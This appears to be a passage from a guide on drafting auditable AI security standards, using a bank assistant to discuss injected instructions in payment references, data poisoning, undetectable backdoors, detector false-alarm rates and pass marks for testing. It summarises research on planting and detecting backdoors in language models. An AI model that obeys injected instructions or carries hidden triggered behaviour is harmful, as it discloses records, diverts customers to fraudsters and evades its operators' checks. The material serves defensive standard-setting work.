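The draft makes an exception for individual test methods. A standard can include them in a separate section if they are needed for results to be *repeatable* (the same tester gets the same result twice) and *reproducible* (a different tester gets the same result).

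AI security needs this exception more than most fields. Suppose two laboratories test whether the hospital's model resists membership inference. One sends it 100 queries, sees only its yes-or-no predictions and identifies no patients. The other sends it 100,000 queries, sees its confidence scores and identifies dozens. Both have tested "resistance to membership inference", and neither has made a mistake if there is no agreed method.

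ETSI's EN 304 223 contains no test methods, and the companion document on assessment, TS 104 216, isn't binding. Two auditors can therefore use different methods, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have applied the standard properly.

### How the Commission's consultants assess a draft

Independent experts, called HAS (harmonised standards) consultants, check the drafts of a harmonised standard before the Commission cites it. According to CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, they assess a draft before the public enquiry, during it and again before the formal vote. They normally have 35 days for each assessment.

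The consultants' template turns the rule on verifiability into individual items:

- Item 1.2.12 counts the absence of reproducible tests or assessment methods as critical.
- Item 1.2.15 counts a missing risk assessment as critical.
- Item 4.5 rejects requirements that nobody can verify and that leave users to decide how to apply them.

CENELEC calls the consultants' form the "Generic Common Checklist" in a procedure dated March 2024, so a committee should check these item numbers against the current form.

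An assessment can end in "compliant", "lack of compliance" or "conditional compliance". Consultants may use "conditional compliance" only for problems with the dates of normative references, so a consultant who finds a serious problem with verifiability must choose between the other two, even if the draft is good apart from a few vague sentences.

A finding of "lack of compliance" doesn't delay the enquiry, but one made before the formal vote stops the vote from starting. The committee can then revise the text, ask for a meeting or challenge the finding. If it can't resolve the problem, the remaining options include removing the standard's link to the legislation and abandoning the project. The Commission decides for itself whether to cite the standard, so a good report from the consultant doesn't guarantee citation.

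The consultants can't take part in drafting. A consultant can object that "adequate" is subjective, but the committee has to find the replacement wording itself.

CENELEC's ordinary procedure also gives a hurried committee a reason to keep vague wording. One condition for skipping the formal vote is that the committee makes no technical changes after the enquiry, and replacing "adequate" with a measurable limit would almost certainly be a technical change. JTC 21 sent prEN 18282 through the CEN enquiry, and CEN's rules may differ in detail, but the incentive would be much the same.

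### Applying these criteria to prEN 18282

According to its scope, prEN 18282 is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves" a goal related to a vulnerability. These criteria are needed because "adequately" alone would be as subjective as "of adequate strength".

The natural places for the criteria seem to be "Required outcomes" in clause 5 and "Acceptance criteria" in clause 11. According to the table of contents, neither takes up a full page. That is enough space to tell providers to set and justify criteria, but hardly enough to set them for five families of attack on every type of high-risk system. If the draft leaves the criteria to providers, an auditor can verify that a provider set some but must still judge whether they are good enough. A strict consultant could object to that under item 4.5.

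The draft's headings suggest that it does better on item 1.2.12. Clause 11 has headings for testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms, and for red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker). The whole clause is less than four pages long, however. CEN-CENELEC states that the document has no normative references, so it can't make another standard's test methods binding. Any reproducible method therefore has to fit into those pages, along with the rules on when to test and what the attacker is assumed to know. The item also accepts "assessment methods", which could include a document review, so the draft may pass without a full test procedure, although a document review wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two laboratories.

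Item 1.2.15 is harder to apply. Clause 9 covers how providers determine the risks of their own systems, but a consultant may also want to see the committee's analysis of the risks the standard is supposed to reduce. If JTC 21 relied on clause 9 alone, it would be asking providers for a risk analysis without having done one itself. CENELEC lists a risk assessment among the documents a committee can submit with its draft.

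The definitions also depend on what a measure is intended to do. CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as a measure "intended to identify" threats or attacks, and "control" as a measure "intended to limit, contain, or manage" their consequences. Under these definitions, a filter that has never caught an attack is still a detection measure if it was intended to catch them. If a clause only required providers to have measures to detect data poisoning, an auditor would therefore be checking the providers' intentions. The committee could keep the definitions if each requirement also stated what the measure has to achieve.

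Other definitions depend on words that two auditors could read differently. An adversarial example, for instance, is an input with a "small" change that causes "significantly different and unwanted" behaviour. If a tester changes a third of the pixels in a photograph, the provider can argue that the change wasn't small and that the failure doesn't count. An image recognition standard could set a limit on the change, while a general standard covering both photographs and bank messages would have to leave the limit to the provider, but could require the provider to record one before the test.

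### Four kinds of requirement

Requirements differ in what the auditor examines. An *outcome* requirement concerns how the system behaves, a *control* requirement concerns whether a safeguard is in place, a *process* requirement concerns what the organisation does, and a *documentation* requirement concerns what it has written down.

| Kind | Example for the bank | What meeting it proves | How to meet it on paper only |
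|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The assistant discloses no other customer's record in the test | This version resisted these attacks | Choose weak attacks |
| Control | A clerk approves each refund | The safeguard exists | Let the clerk approve everything without reading it |
| Process | The bank reviews its threat model every six months | People did the work at the stated time | Hold the meeting and change only the date |
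| Documentation | The bank records where its help articles come from | Somebody wrote it down | Copy the paragraph from another system |

An outcome requirement gives the strongest evidence because it concerns what an attacker can do. It also leaves the bank free to choose its safeguards. But it takes the most work to check, and the evidence becomes weaker as soon as the supplier changes the model. For some attacks, such as a well-hidden backdoor, there may be no good enough test.

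Control requirements are easier to check, but an auditor has to check whether the safeguard works as well as whether it exists. If the log shows that the clerk approved 300 refunds in ten minutes, he spent two seconds on each and can't have read them. ETSI provision 5.1.4-3 helps a little by requiring organisations to design and verify the technical measures that support human oversight when that oversight serves as a risk control.

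Process requirements are the best way to deal with attacks that nobody knows about yet, since no one can write a test for those attacks. These requirements also suit organisations with many systems. But a bank can hold every review on time and still miss the same open database login in each one.

Documentation is the easiest requirement to fake and to underestimate. A record of where training data came from doesn't stop an attack, but investigators may need it afterwards. Such a record is most useful when someone else will rely on it, because a false or empty one will then cause noticeable problems.

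A committee should therefore combine outcome, control, process and documentation requirements. For disclosure of customer records, it should start with an outcome that an auditor can test, and add a control that limits the damage if the test missed something. A process requirement can then keep both up to date, and the documentation should record only what the auditor or an investigator will need.

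### Rewriting "withstand adversarial AI attacks"

Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires Developers and System Operators to design and build AI systems that can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. The provision reads like an outcome requirement, but it has no criterion for judging whether a system meets it.

The provision supports different conclusions about the bank's assistant, depending on what an auditor checks. One auditor might see a filter for injected instructions, a sensible design document and a trained team, and conclude that the bank designed the assistant to withstand attacks. Another might send a customer one cent with an instruction in the payment reference, get the assistant to disclose a balance, and conclude that it doesn't withstand them.

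Read literally, "withstand" would fail almost every system. ETSI itself acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Read generously, it would pass any system whose designers had thought about attacks. A committee could repair it in these steps:

1. Split the sentence. Attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures need different tests, so each should have its own provision. This rewrite covers only attacks through a running system's inputs.
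2. Choose an actor. The bank's supplier develops the model, but only the bank knows what the finished assistant can reach. The System Operator should therefore be responsible for the test of the whole system.
3. Specify the attacks. The operator's threat model is a good source, but a short minimum list prevents it from leaving out the difficult ones.
4. Replace "withstand" with an acceptance criterion that the operator records before the test.
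5. State when the test has to take place, including after changes.
6. Specify records that would let someone else repeat the test.

The result could read:

> a) The System Operator shall list the attacks that anyone could carry out through the system's inputs. The list shall address evasion, direct prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, and shall give a reason for ruling out any of them. b) The System Operator shall record an acceptance criterion for each listed attack before testing begins. c) The System Operator shall test the system against each listed attack before deployment, and again before deploying a change to the model, system prompt or permissions. d) The System Operator shall not deploy a version that fails any criterion. e) The System Operator shall keep the test inputs, the number of attempts, the results and the system's version and settings, so that another tester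 can repeat the test.

The two auditors now have much less to disagree about. If the bank changed the system prompt on 3 March and last tested the assistant on 12 January, it has broken (c). An auditor can see this from the two dates without knowing anything about prompt injection. An auditor with more expertise can repeat the test under (e) and compare the results.

The new version is longer but gives a weaker guarantee. A bank that passes every test conforms even if a new kind of attack succeeds the following week. Under the old wording, an injured customer could at least have argued that the system hadn't withstood an attack. The new version also drops data poisoning, which ETSI counts as an adversarial attack but which may happen long before the operator sees the model. Data poisoning therefore needs its own requirement.

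The bank could still set itself an easy criterion, such as stopping six attacks out of ten, but the rewrite requires it to put the figure in writing, where a buyer or an auditor can question it.

The amount of testing could also be a problem for small operators. A shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours can keep its list short, but under (c) it would have to repeat the tests whenever it reworded the greeting. A committee could exempt changes that the operator has reviewed and recorded as harmless. This would spare the shop some testing, but a careless operator could use the exemption to avoid testing.

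### Rewriting "proportionate protections"

Provision 5.2.1-4.2 requires Developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights "could be confidential". The provision names an actor, but its condition and criterion are both vague. It doesn't specify who decides what could be confidential, or whether the protections should be proportionate to the harm, the cost or the Developer's budget. It also doesn't specify whether the protections must cover only the theft of files or also information that users can work out from the model's answers.

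The rewrite should therefore begin with facts about the data, as these are harder to argue about than attitudes to risk. It can then require a minimum for each way in which confidential information could get out, and add a general duty for cases where the minimum isn't enough:

> a) The Developer shall record whether each training dataset and each set of model weights is confidential. A dataset is confidential if it contains unpublished information about identifiable people, or if a law or contract forbids its disclosure. Weights are confidential if the Developer has not published them.
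>
> b) Only accounts on a list that a named manager approved in the past six months shall be able to read confidential datasets or weights.
>
> c) Before releasing a model trained on unpublished information about identifiable people, the Developer shall test whether a user could determine that a particular person's record was in the training data. The tester shall have at least the access that users will have, and the Developer shall record the acceptance criterion before the test.
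>
> d) The Developer shall apply further protections in proportion to the harm that disclosure could cause to anyone, and shall record its reasons.

An auditor can check (b) in a few minutes by trying to open a dataset with an account that isn't on the list. The weather company has to restrict access to its unpublished weights, but it can skip the test in (c) because it trained its model on public readings. The hospital has to do both and can no longer rely on a line in its terms of use.

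The definition in (a) also excludes some data that "could be confidential" would probably have covered. The power company's wind farm readings may be commercially sensitive, but they contain nothing about people and no law or contract forbids their disclosure. The committee could add trade secrets to the definition, but Developers and auditors would then disagree about what counts as one.

A Developer can also technically satisfy (b) by approving a list of 4,000 accounts. The auditor could count the accounts and ask why each person needs access, but the provision sets no limit. A single limit wouldn't suit every Developer, because ten accounts would be enough for a start-up but too few for a hospital group.

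Paragraph (d) deliberately keeps the vague word. Without it, a company whose weights interest a foreign intelligence service could stop at an access list. CENELEC's ban on subjective phrases would probably keep (d) out of a harmonised standard, so a committee drafting one would have to work out the higher levels of protection in advance. For a voluntary baseline, a checkable minimum plus a general duty seems the better compromise.

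The rewrite also changes policy, since paragraph (c) requires part of what ETSI only recommends in provision 5.2.5-4. Clarifying a vague provision often has this effect, because vague wording can hide a disagreement within the committee. Members who want compulsory tests and members who don't can all vote for "proportionate protections". A drafter who proposes clearer wording will probably reopen that disagreement.

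### Do precise rules invite gaming?

Critics of precise requirements argue that companies will do only what the text says. If a standard listed 200 injection messages that an assistant had to resist, developers could train their filters to recognise those 200. Every assistant would pass, but a message not on the list might still work on all of them. Attackers can read the standard too, so they would know which messages to avoid.

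Precise rules also go out of date quickly. CENELEC recommends that committees allow at least 50 weeks to draft a harmonised standard before the enquiry and 18 weeks to deal with comments and prepare the final draft. That is about sixteen months, not counting the enquiry, so a list of attacks from the first drafting meeting would be out of date before anyone could be audited against it.

Both objections are sound when a requirement prescribes a particular technique or a fixed set of attacks, but they are much weaker when it prescribes what evidence the operator must produce. Setting the criterion before the test and keeping enough records to repeat it will remain good practice as new attacks appear. Vague requirements do not prevent gaming, because a company that wants to do as little as possible can choose the most convenient meaning of "proportionate".

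A harmonised standard cannot easily keep its list of attacks current by referring to a separate catalogue that experts update every few months. According to CENELEC, normative references should in principle be to EN, ISO or IEC standards, and they should be dated unless certain conditions apply. A binding reference to the latest version of an online catalogue would probably not qualify, and a dated reference would again fix the list at one version.

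The standard could instead require each provider to choose a public catalogue, record its name and version, and use a version no more than six months old at the time of the test. The auditor could check all of this. A provider might choose the catalogue whose attacks are easiest to defend against, but the auditor would see which one it had chosen. The standard could also require the tester to write some new attacks that the developers haven't seen, to make it harder for them to prepare only for known examples.

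### Tracing a threat through to the evidence

Even well-written requirements don't help much if nobody can see which threats they address. A *traceability table* links each threat to the risk it creates, the measure against it, the requirement that the measure helps to meet and the evidence that it works. The bank's table could begin like this, using provisions of EN 304 223:

| Threat | Risk | Measure | Requirement | Evidence |
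|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's payment reference makes the assistant disclose another customer's record | Harm to that customer | The database returns only the logged-in customer's records | 5.1.2-6, on permissions | A failed attempt to read a second customer's record through the assistant's login |
| A customer injects instructions to obtain a refund | Loss of up to €200 per refund | The payment software checks each refund against a real charge | 5.1.3-1.3, on controls for identified risks | 20 rejected requests, with the date and software version |
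| An intruder puts a fraudster's phone number in a help article | Customers call the fraudster | A second editor approves every change | 5.2.1-2, on tracking and securing assets | Version history and approvals |
| The supplier's new model obeys injected instructions more often | More successful attacks | The bank repeats its tests before switching | 5.2.3-3, on re-running evaluations | A test report that names the new model version |
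| A stranger's payment reference makes the assistant give out a fraudster's phone number | Customers call the fraudster | Filter for injected instructions | 5.1.2-2, on withstanding attacks | None yet |

The empty cell in the last row is the most useful part of the table. The bank has bought a filter and assigned it to a requirement, but it has no evidence that the filter stops this attack. If the threats, controls and documents were in separate lists, the bank might not have noticed that this evidence was missing.

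The bank can read the table from left to right to find threats without a measure and measures without evidence. It can also read from right to left to find tests and controls that no longer address any threat, perhaps because it removed the feature they protected. Some requirements, such as the vulnerability disclosure policy in provision 5.2.2-4, have no specific threat, and the bank shouldn't invent one to fill the row.

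The table also shows what a change affects. If the bank wants to replace its database, it can look up every risk that depends on the old database's access restriction and repeat the tests for those risks. CEN-CENELEC also seems to want such links, since the headings in prEN 18282 that link vulnerabilities and threats also mention measures.

Larger tables need more care. A company with 30 risks and 65 controls has about two controls per risk on average, but a serious risk could still have none. There are also 1,950 possible links between a risk and a control, and a cautious compliance officer may tick hundreds of them. "Staff training" could then appear as a measure against all 30 risks, including theft of the model by an outsider who never contacts the staff.

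The company can prevent this by writing, for each link, one sentence that explains how the measure stops the attack or limits the harm. The sentence for the database restriction is easy to write: "Even if the model follows the stranger's instructions, the database rejects the request." If nobody can write the sentence for a link, the company should delete the link. If that leaves a risk with no measures, the company has found a gap that the ticks had hidden.

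## Setting requirements for attacks that are hard to detect

The bank's traceability table listed no evidence for the filter for injected instructions, but the bank could get some by testing it. With other attacks, a developer may never find out whether a measure worked. ETSI acknowledges in provision 5.2.4-2 of EN 304 223 that developers may discover poisoned data late, "if at all", so it requires them to record where the data came from instead of requiring them to detect poisoning. Developers can keep these records whether or not anyone has attacked them.

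### Why these attacks look normal

An attacker who poisons training data often wants to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so it passes normal tests. Suppose the trigger is a two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are 2.5 billion such phrases, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about a month to try them all. Three-word phrases would take about 4,000 years. A trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing, and nobody can list all the possible topics and styles.

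The poisoned examples can be just as hard to find in the data. Anomaly detectors look for examples that differ from the rest, but stealthier poisoned examples appear statistically benign, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

Model extraction uses queries that any paying customer could send. A company choosing a translation model might send it 5,000 varied sentences to test its quality, and a competitor trying to copy the model might send the same 5,000. They differ only in what they do with the translations on their own computers, which the developer's logs don't record. A high volume of queries is a clue, but the developer's best customers send many queries too.

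Injected instructions are ordinary text. The sentence "Please call this number to confirm your refund" is helpful in an article by the bank's editors but fraudulent in a stranger's payment reference. A filter that checks only the sentence has to treat both cases the same way.

An auditor also cannot assume that a filter for one attack will catch another. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports a test of ready-made input scanners on backdoor triggers, with 100 prompts for each combination of scanner and trigger. A scanner for gibberish flagged 70% of the prompts that contained lookalike characters. Triggers made of ordinary words got past the scanners almost every time, including a classifier built to catch prompt injection.

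### How little poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a few bad documents have no effect when mixed with millions of good ones. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was fairly harmless and made the model produce gibberish when it met the trigger.

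The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

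The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. A more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

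A standard therefore can't treat some small percentage of unchecked data as safe. If an inspector checked 1% of the documents by hand, the sample would contain only two or three of the 250 planted ones, and the inspector would still have to recognise them. A filter that removed at least 150 would do better, because it would leave at most 100, the number with which the attack failed. But the developer wouldn't know that the filter had removed enough, and an attacker who expected a filter could plant more documents.

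### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A dishonest company that trains the model itself can hide a backdoor much better than an outsider who plants documents on the web. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires such a company to build a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

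The researchers proved two results about what the bank could find out:

- If the bank can only query the model, the company can put a backdoor into any classifier, and the bank can't find even one input on which it differs from the honest version.
- If the bank can inspect everything, including the parameters and the training data, it still can't distinguish the two. But the proof covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and doesn't extend to large language models.

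Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, as most cryptography does. They also assume a malicious trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because statistical methods had already found some. The paper shows that a bank can't rule out a backdoor by testing a model from a trainer it doesn't trust, but it doesn't prove that looking for poisoned data is hopeless.

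Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that defenders have some hope of recognising a backdoor's triggers when the attacker controls only the answers that the poisoned examples teach the model. The backdoor works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. If a model can learn this, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger followed a learnable rule, the attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the rule was too hard to learn, both did no better than chance.

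However, the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, and usually has none until after an incident. Kaneko's result is about working out the trigger and doesn't address how to detect that a backdoor exists. It is still a good reason to keep the full text of suspicious exchanges. The logs required by ETSI provision 5.4.2-1 may not be enough, because the provision doesn't require them to include what the user wrote. A committee that added this requirement would also have to limit how long operators keep customers' private messages.

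### What detectors can do in 2026

Training-data filters work well on the kind of poisoned data they were designed to catch. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran the same types of filter on a conventional kind of poisoned data and on a subtler kind. The filters caught all of the conventional samples but at most about 6% of the subtle ones, and they flagged clean data about as often as the subtle samples. Even a filter given a full description of the attack did little better.

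The subtle attack also survived two of the statistical methods that Goldwasser and colleagues had cited. Their expectation could still be right if someone builds a better detector, but developers can't use one until then. The main experiments do favour the attacker, since every training sample was poisoned. That is closer to buying all of a model's fine-tuning data from one dishonest supplier than to collecting it from the web.

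Other filters compare new data with a small set of examples that the developer trusts. According to *SAGE* (2026), five leading methods of this type break down when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned. A standard that requires such a filter would therefore also need to specify how the developer must check the trusted examples.

A company that downloads a finished model can scan the model instead of its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It extracts memorised text and looks for phrases that make the model react suspiciously. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

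This is impressive for a tool that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about one time in eighteen. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the work as research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner doesn't work on proprietary ones. The bank rents its model from a supplier, so it couldn't run the scan itself.

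The scanner's premise also seems to hold better for some backdoors than for others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Backdoors are harder to find for testers who can only query a model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two query-only methods on six backdoored models. The better method found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts and the other in 0.83%, and neither found a trigger in one of the models. Even if each attempt had an independent 2.16% chance of success, 100 attempts would find nothing about one time in nine.

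Knowing what a backdoor does isn't always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues took a known malicious behaviour and tried to work out what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A published false-alarm rate may not apply to someone else's model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that one detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes a model. A correction removed these false alarms, but the detector's earlier rate came entirely from models trained in one way. An auditor who sees "no false positives" in a report should ask which models were tested.

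### Why "shall detect attacks" cannot be audited

Suppose a standard required the bank to detect attacks on its assistant, and the bank showed the auditor a log with no confirmed attacks. Perhaps nobody attacked the assistant, or perhaps the filter missed every attempt. With four attacks a day, a filter that caught 5% of them would produce no genuine alerts on about four days out of five.

A log with some confirmed attacks isn't much better. The average number of genuine alerts is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that the filter catches:

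genuine alerts = attacks × detection rate

The auditor can count the alerts but doesn't know the number of attacks or the detection rate. An average of 3.8 genuine alerts a day could mean 4 attacks a day and a detection rate of 95%, or 38 attacks a day and a rate of 10%. In the first case the bank misses one attack every five days, and in the second it misses about 34 a day. Two competent auditors could therefore read the same log and disagree about whether the bank conforms.

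CEN-CENELEC can't leave detection out of prEN 18282, because the AI Act's article on cybersecurity includes the verb "detect". Each "Detect" section of the draft therefore needs something an auditor can measure.

#### Too many alerts to read

Requiring a high detection rate isn't enough, because false alarms matter just as much. Suppose the bank's assistant reads 40,000 messages a day, four of them are attacks, and the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The daily alerts would be:

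- genuine alerts: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- false alerts: 39,996 × 0.01 ≈ 400

Only 3.8 of about 404 alerts (0.94%) are real, so whoever reads them would find more than a hundred false alarms for each real one. Even a false-alarm rate that sounds low produces this many because there are 10,000 times as many harmless messages as attacks.

At two minutes per alert, the bank would need thirteen and a half hours of staff time a day. At €30 an hour, the rate used for the refund clerk, this would cost about €147,000 a year. Automatically blocking every flagged message would save the staff time but also block 400 legitimate messages a day.

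The table shows how much depends on the rate of false alarms if the filter still catches 95% of attacks:

| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 404 | 0.94% | 13.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 44 | 8.7% | 1.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 8 | 49% | 16 minutes |

A bank can usually reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but the filter then misses more attacks. If a requirement mentions only the detection rate or only the false-alarm rate, the bank could meet it by letting the other get worse. For example, a filter that flagged every message would have a perfect detection rate, but it would also flag every legitimate message.

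A requirement for overall accuracy would be even worse. The filter that never flags anything classifies 39,996 of 40,000 messages correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99.99% accurate.

### What a standard can require instead

A committee can require measures that the bank or its supplier can take, and that an auditor can check, even if no one knows whether an attack has taken place. EN 304 223 already mentions most of these measures, though often only as recommendations.

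#### Records of data origin

Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording the source and date of public training data. A committee could make this a requirement and also have Developers keep a cryptographic hash of each document as they downloaded it. If a website's operator reports an attack and publishes the altered text, the Developer can check whether its copy matches. An auditor could pick 50 training documents at random and ask for the source, date and hash of each.

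Because their filters failed, Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with checks on the whole dataset and audits after training. They didn't test whether the records would have exposed their attack, and the audits were unreliable. When they questioned the models directly, the answers seemed suspicious in 100% of tests on poisoned models but also in 30% of tests on a clean one. The audits did much worse on models whose hidden behaviour needed a trigger.

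Records also don't prove that a source was honest. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues could have come from 250 websites, each recorded without error. The records become useful only when someone reports a problem with a source, so Developers also need someone to receive these reports and search the records for that source.

#### Hashes of model components

A hospital that downloads a model can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the one the Developer must release under provision 5.2.4-1.2. If an intruder has replaced the file on the way, the two won't match. An auditor can repeat the comparison without knowing anything about machine learning.

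ETSI requires the Developer to publish the hash but doesn't expressly require the hospital to check it. Provision 5.2.1-2 probably covers the check, since it requires organisations to have processes to authenticate their assets, but an explicit requirement would remove the doubt. The hash also needs to reach the hospital by a different route from the file, because an intruder who controls the download page could otherwise replace both.

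A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the Developer released. The dishonest company in Goldwasser and colleagues' example could publish a correct hash of its backdoored loan model. The hash would also match if the Developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

The provision is even less useful for the bank's assistant, because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the bank has no model file to check. The bank can still use hashes to check what it holds itself, such as its help articles and system prompt.

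#### Planted test attacks

The bank can measure its detection rate by sending its own attacks and counting how many its staff catch. Because the number of attacks is known, the auditor can work out the detection rate from the log. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags.

Researchers use this method too. Nobody would know that the Microsoft scanner missed five of 41 models if its developers hadn't known which ones contained a backdoor. No provision of EN 304 223 requires operators to measure detection like this, but a committee could write:

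> a) The System Operator shall list the attacks that its monitoring is meant to detect. b) At least once a month, the System Operator shall send at least 50 test attacks of each listed kind through the system, without warning the staff who review alerts. c) The System Operator shall record how many of the test attacks led staff to act within 24 hours, and how many false alerts the staff received that month. d) For every attack in its threat model that is not on the list, the System Operator shall record which measure limits the harm.

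Paragraph (c) counts what the staff did, because an alert is useless if it goes unread among 400 others. It also pairs the detection rate with the number of false alarms, so the bank can't improve one at the expense of the other without the auditor noticing. Paragraph (d) lets the bank admit that it can't detect an attack such as model poisoning, as long as it has taken some other measure against it.

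The tests have to be safe even if they succeed, so the bank should send them through test accounts with invented customers. A successful attack then won't pay out real money or disclose a real balance. The bank also has to list the tests in a separate record, or investigators may later mistake them for genuine attacks.

The test result applies only to the kinds of attack that the bank planted. Draganov and colleagues' filters would have detected 100% of the poison in a test that used the conventional kind, but then missed at least 94% of the subtle kind. Real attackers also adapt to the defence they face, so the measured detection rate probably overstates the rate against a determined attacker.

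#### Limits on what a compromised system can do

The bank can also assume that an attack will succeed unnoticed, and limit the damage it can do. Its payment check and database restriction both do this. Provision 5.1.2-6, on permissions, supports such limits, and the draft prEN 18282 has a heading for "impact limitation" in its section on model poisoning.

A daily limit on refunds lets the bank estimate its worst-case loss without knowing its detection rate. Suppose the assistant normally refunds €4,500 a day, and the payment software stops at €6,000. On a normal day, unnoticed fraud can cost at most €1,500. If the bank takes 30 days to discover the fraud, it loses at most €45,000. An auditor can test the limit by submitting refund requests until the software refuses one.

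The limit could delay refunds to honest customers, because a failed payment run could produce €20,000 of justified refunds in one day. The bank would need staff who can raise the limit quickly, and an attacker might try to trick them into doing so.

Any limit that leaves the assistant useful still allows some harm. For example, the assistant could give users a fraudster's phone number. Limits are also a weak defence against model extraction, because the attacker collects the same answers that the developer sells.

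#### A known good state

Provision 5.2.1-3.1 recommends that System Operators ensure they can restore a *known good state*, meaning a version of the system from before the attack. ETSI requires them to have a recovery plan (5.2.2-5) and to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI (5.2.1-3), but an operator could meet both requirements with a plan that doesn't include an earlier version to restore.

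A hidden attack is harder to recover from than a crashed disk. Suppose an intruder puts a false phone number into one of the bank's help articles in January and a customer complains in June. If the bank keeps backups for 30 days, every one of them contains the false number. The bank has to keep some versions for longer than an attack could plausibly stay hidden, and it needs a record of changes to identify the last clean version.

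A committee could write:

> The System Operator shall keep at least one restorable version of the system's prompts, settings and retrieved documents from each of the past 12 months. At least once a year, the System Operator shall restore to a test environment a version that is at least six months old, run its security tests on that version, and record the results and the time taken.

The auditor can check the dates and ask the bank to restore a version the auditor chooses. This shows that the bank can return to an earlier version, but calling that version "good" means only that it passed the tests and that nobody has reported a problem with it since.

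The language model itself is the hardest part. The bank depends on its supplier to keep older versions available, and if the supplier's original training data was poisoned, every version may have the same backdoor. The language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that more training on clean data might remove it, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors planted by a malicious trainer can survive further training.

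There may then be no good version of the model to restore, so the bank's recovery plan should include a way to work without that model, such as another supplier's model or a complaints form that goes to human staff. The bank can test this by switching the assistant off for an afternoon and counting how many complaints its staff answer.

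## Testing against the threat model and setting a pass mark

EN 304 223 requires companies to test their AI systems, but it doesn't require the systems to pass. Developers shall ensure that everything they release has been tested as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1), and System Operators shall test before deployment, with support from Developers (5.2.5-2). If the bank's assistant paid out unjustified refunds in half of its tests, the bank would still meet both provisions.

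ETSI only recommends the rest, including the use of independent testers (5.2.5-2.1). Developers should share their findings with System Operators (5.2.5-3) and check whether a model's outputs reveal its training data or other non-public parts (5.2.5-4), or give System Operators or End-users unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4.1).

Without independent testers, the team that built the bank's filter could also write the attacks, run them and judge the results. It would probably try the attacks it had in mind when it built the filter. Provision 5.2.5-4.1 comes closest to covering prompt injection, but it mentions only System Operators and End-users, which leaves out the stranger who hides instructions in a one-cent payment.

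Guidance on the AI Act has a similar gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks for assessors. For robustness to attacks, the assessor examines whether the provider conducts adversarial testing, but the check doesn't specify a result the system must reach. The bank therefore has to set its own pass mark, and the threat model is the best place to start.

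### From a threat to a test

The bank still needs evidence that its filter stops a stranger's payment reference from making the assistant give out a fraudster's phone number. A test plan for this threat needs five entries:

1. **Attack:** the tester hides instructions in the reference line of an incoming payment.
2. **Knowledge:** the tester can read the assistant's replies and knows how the filter works.
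3. **Attempts:** the tester sends 300 different references, and a test customer asks about recent transactions in a new chat each time.
4. **Success:** the reply contains the phone number that the tester planted.
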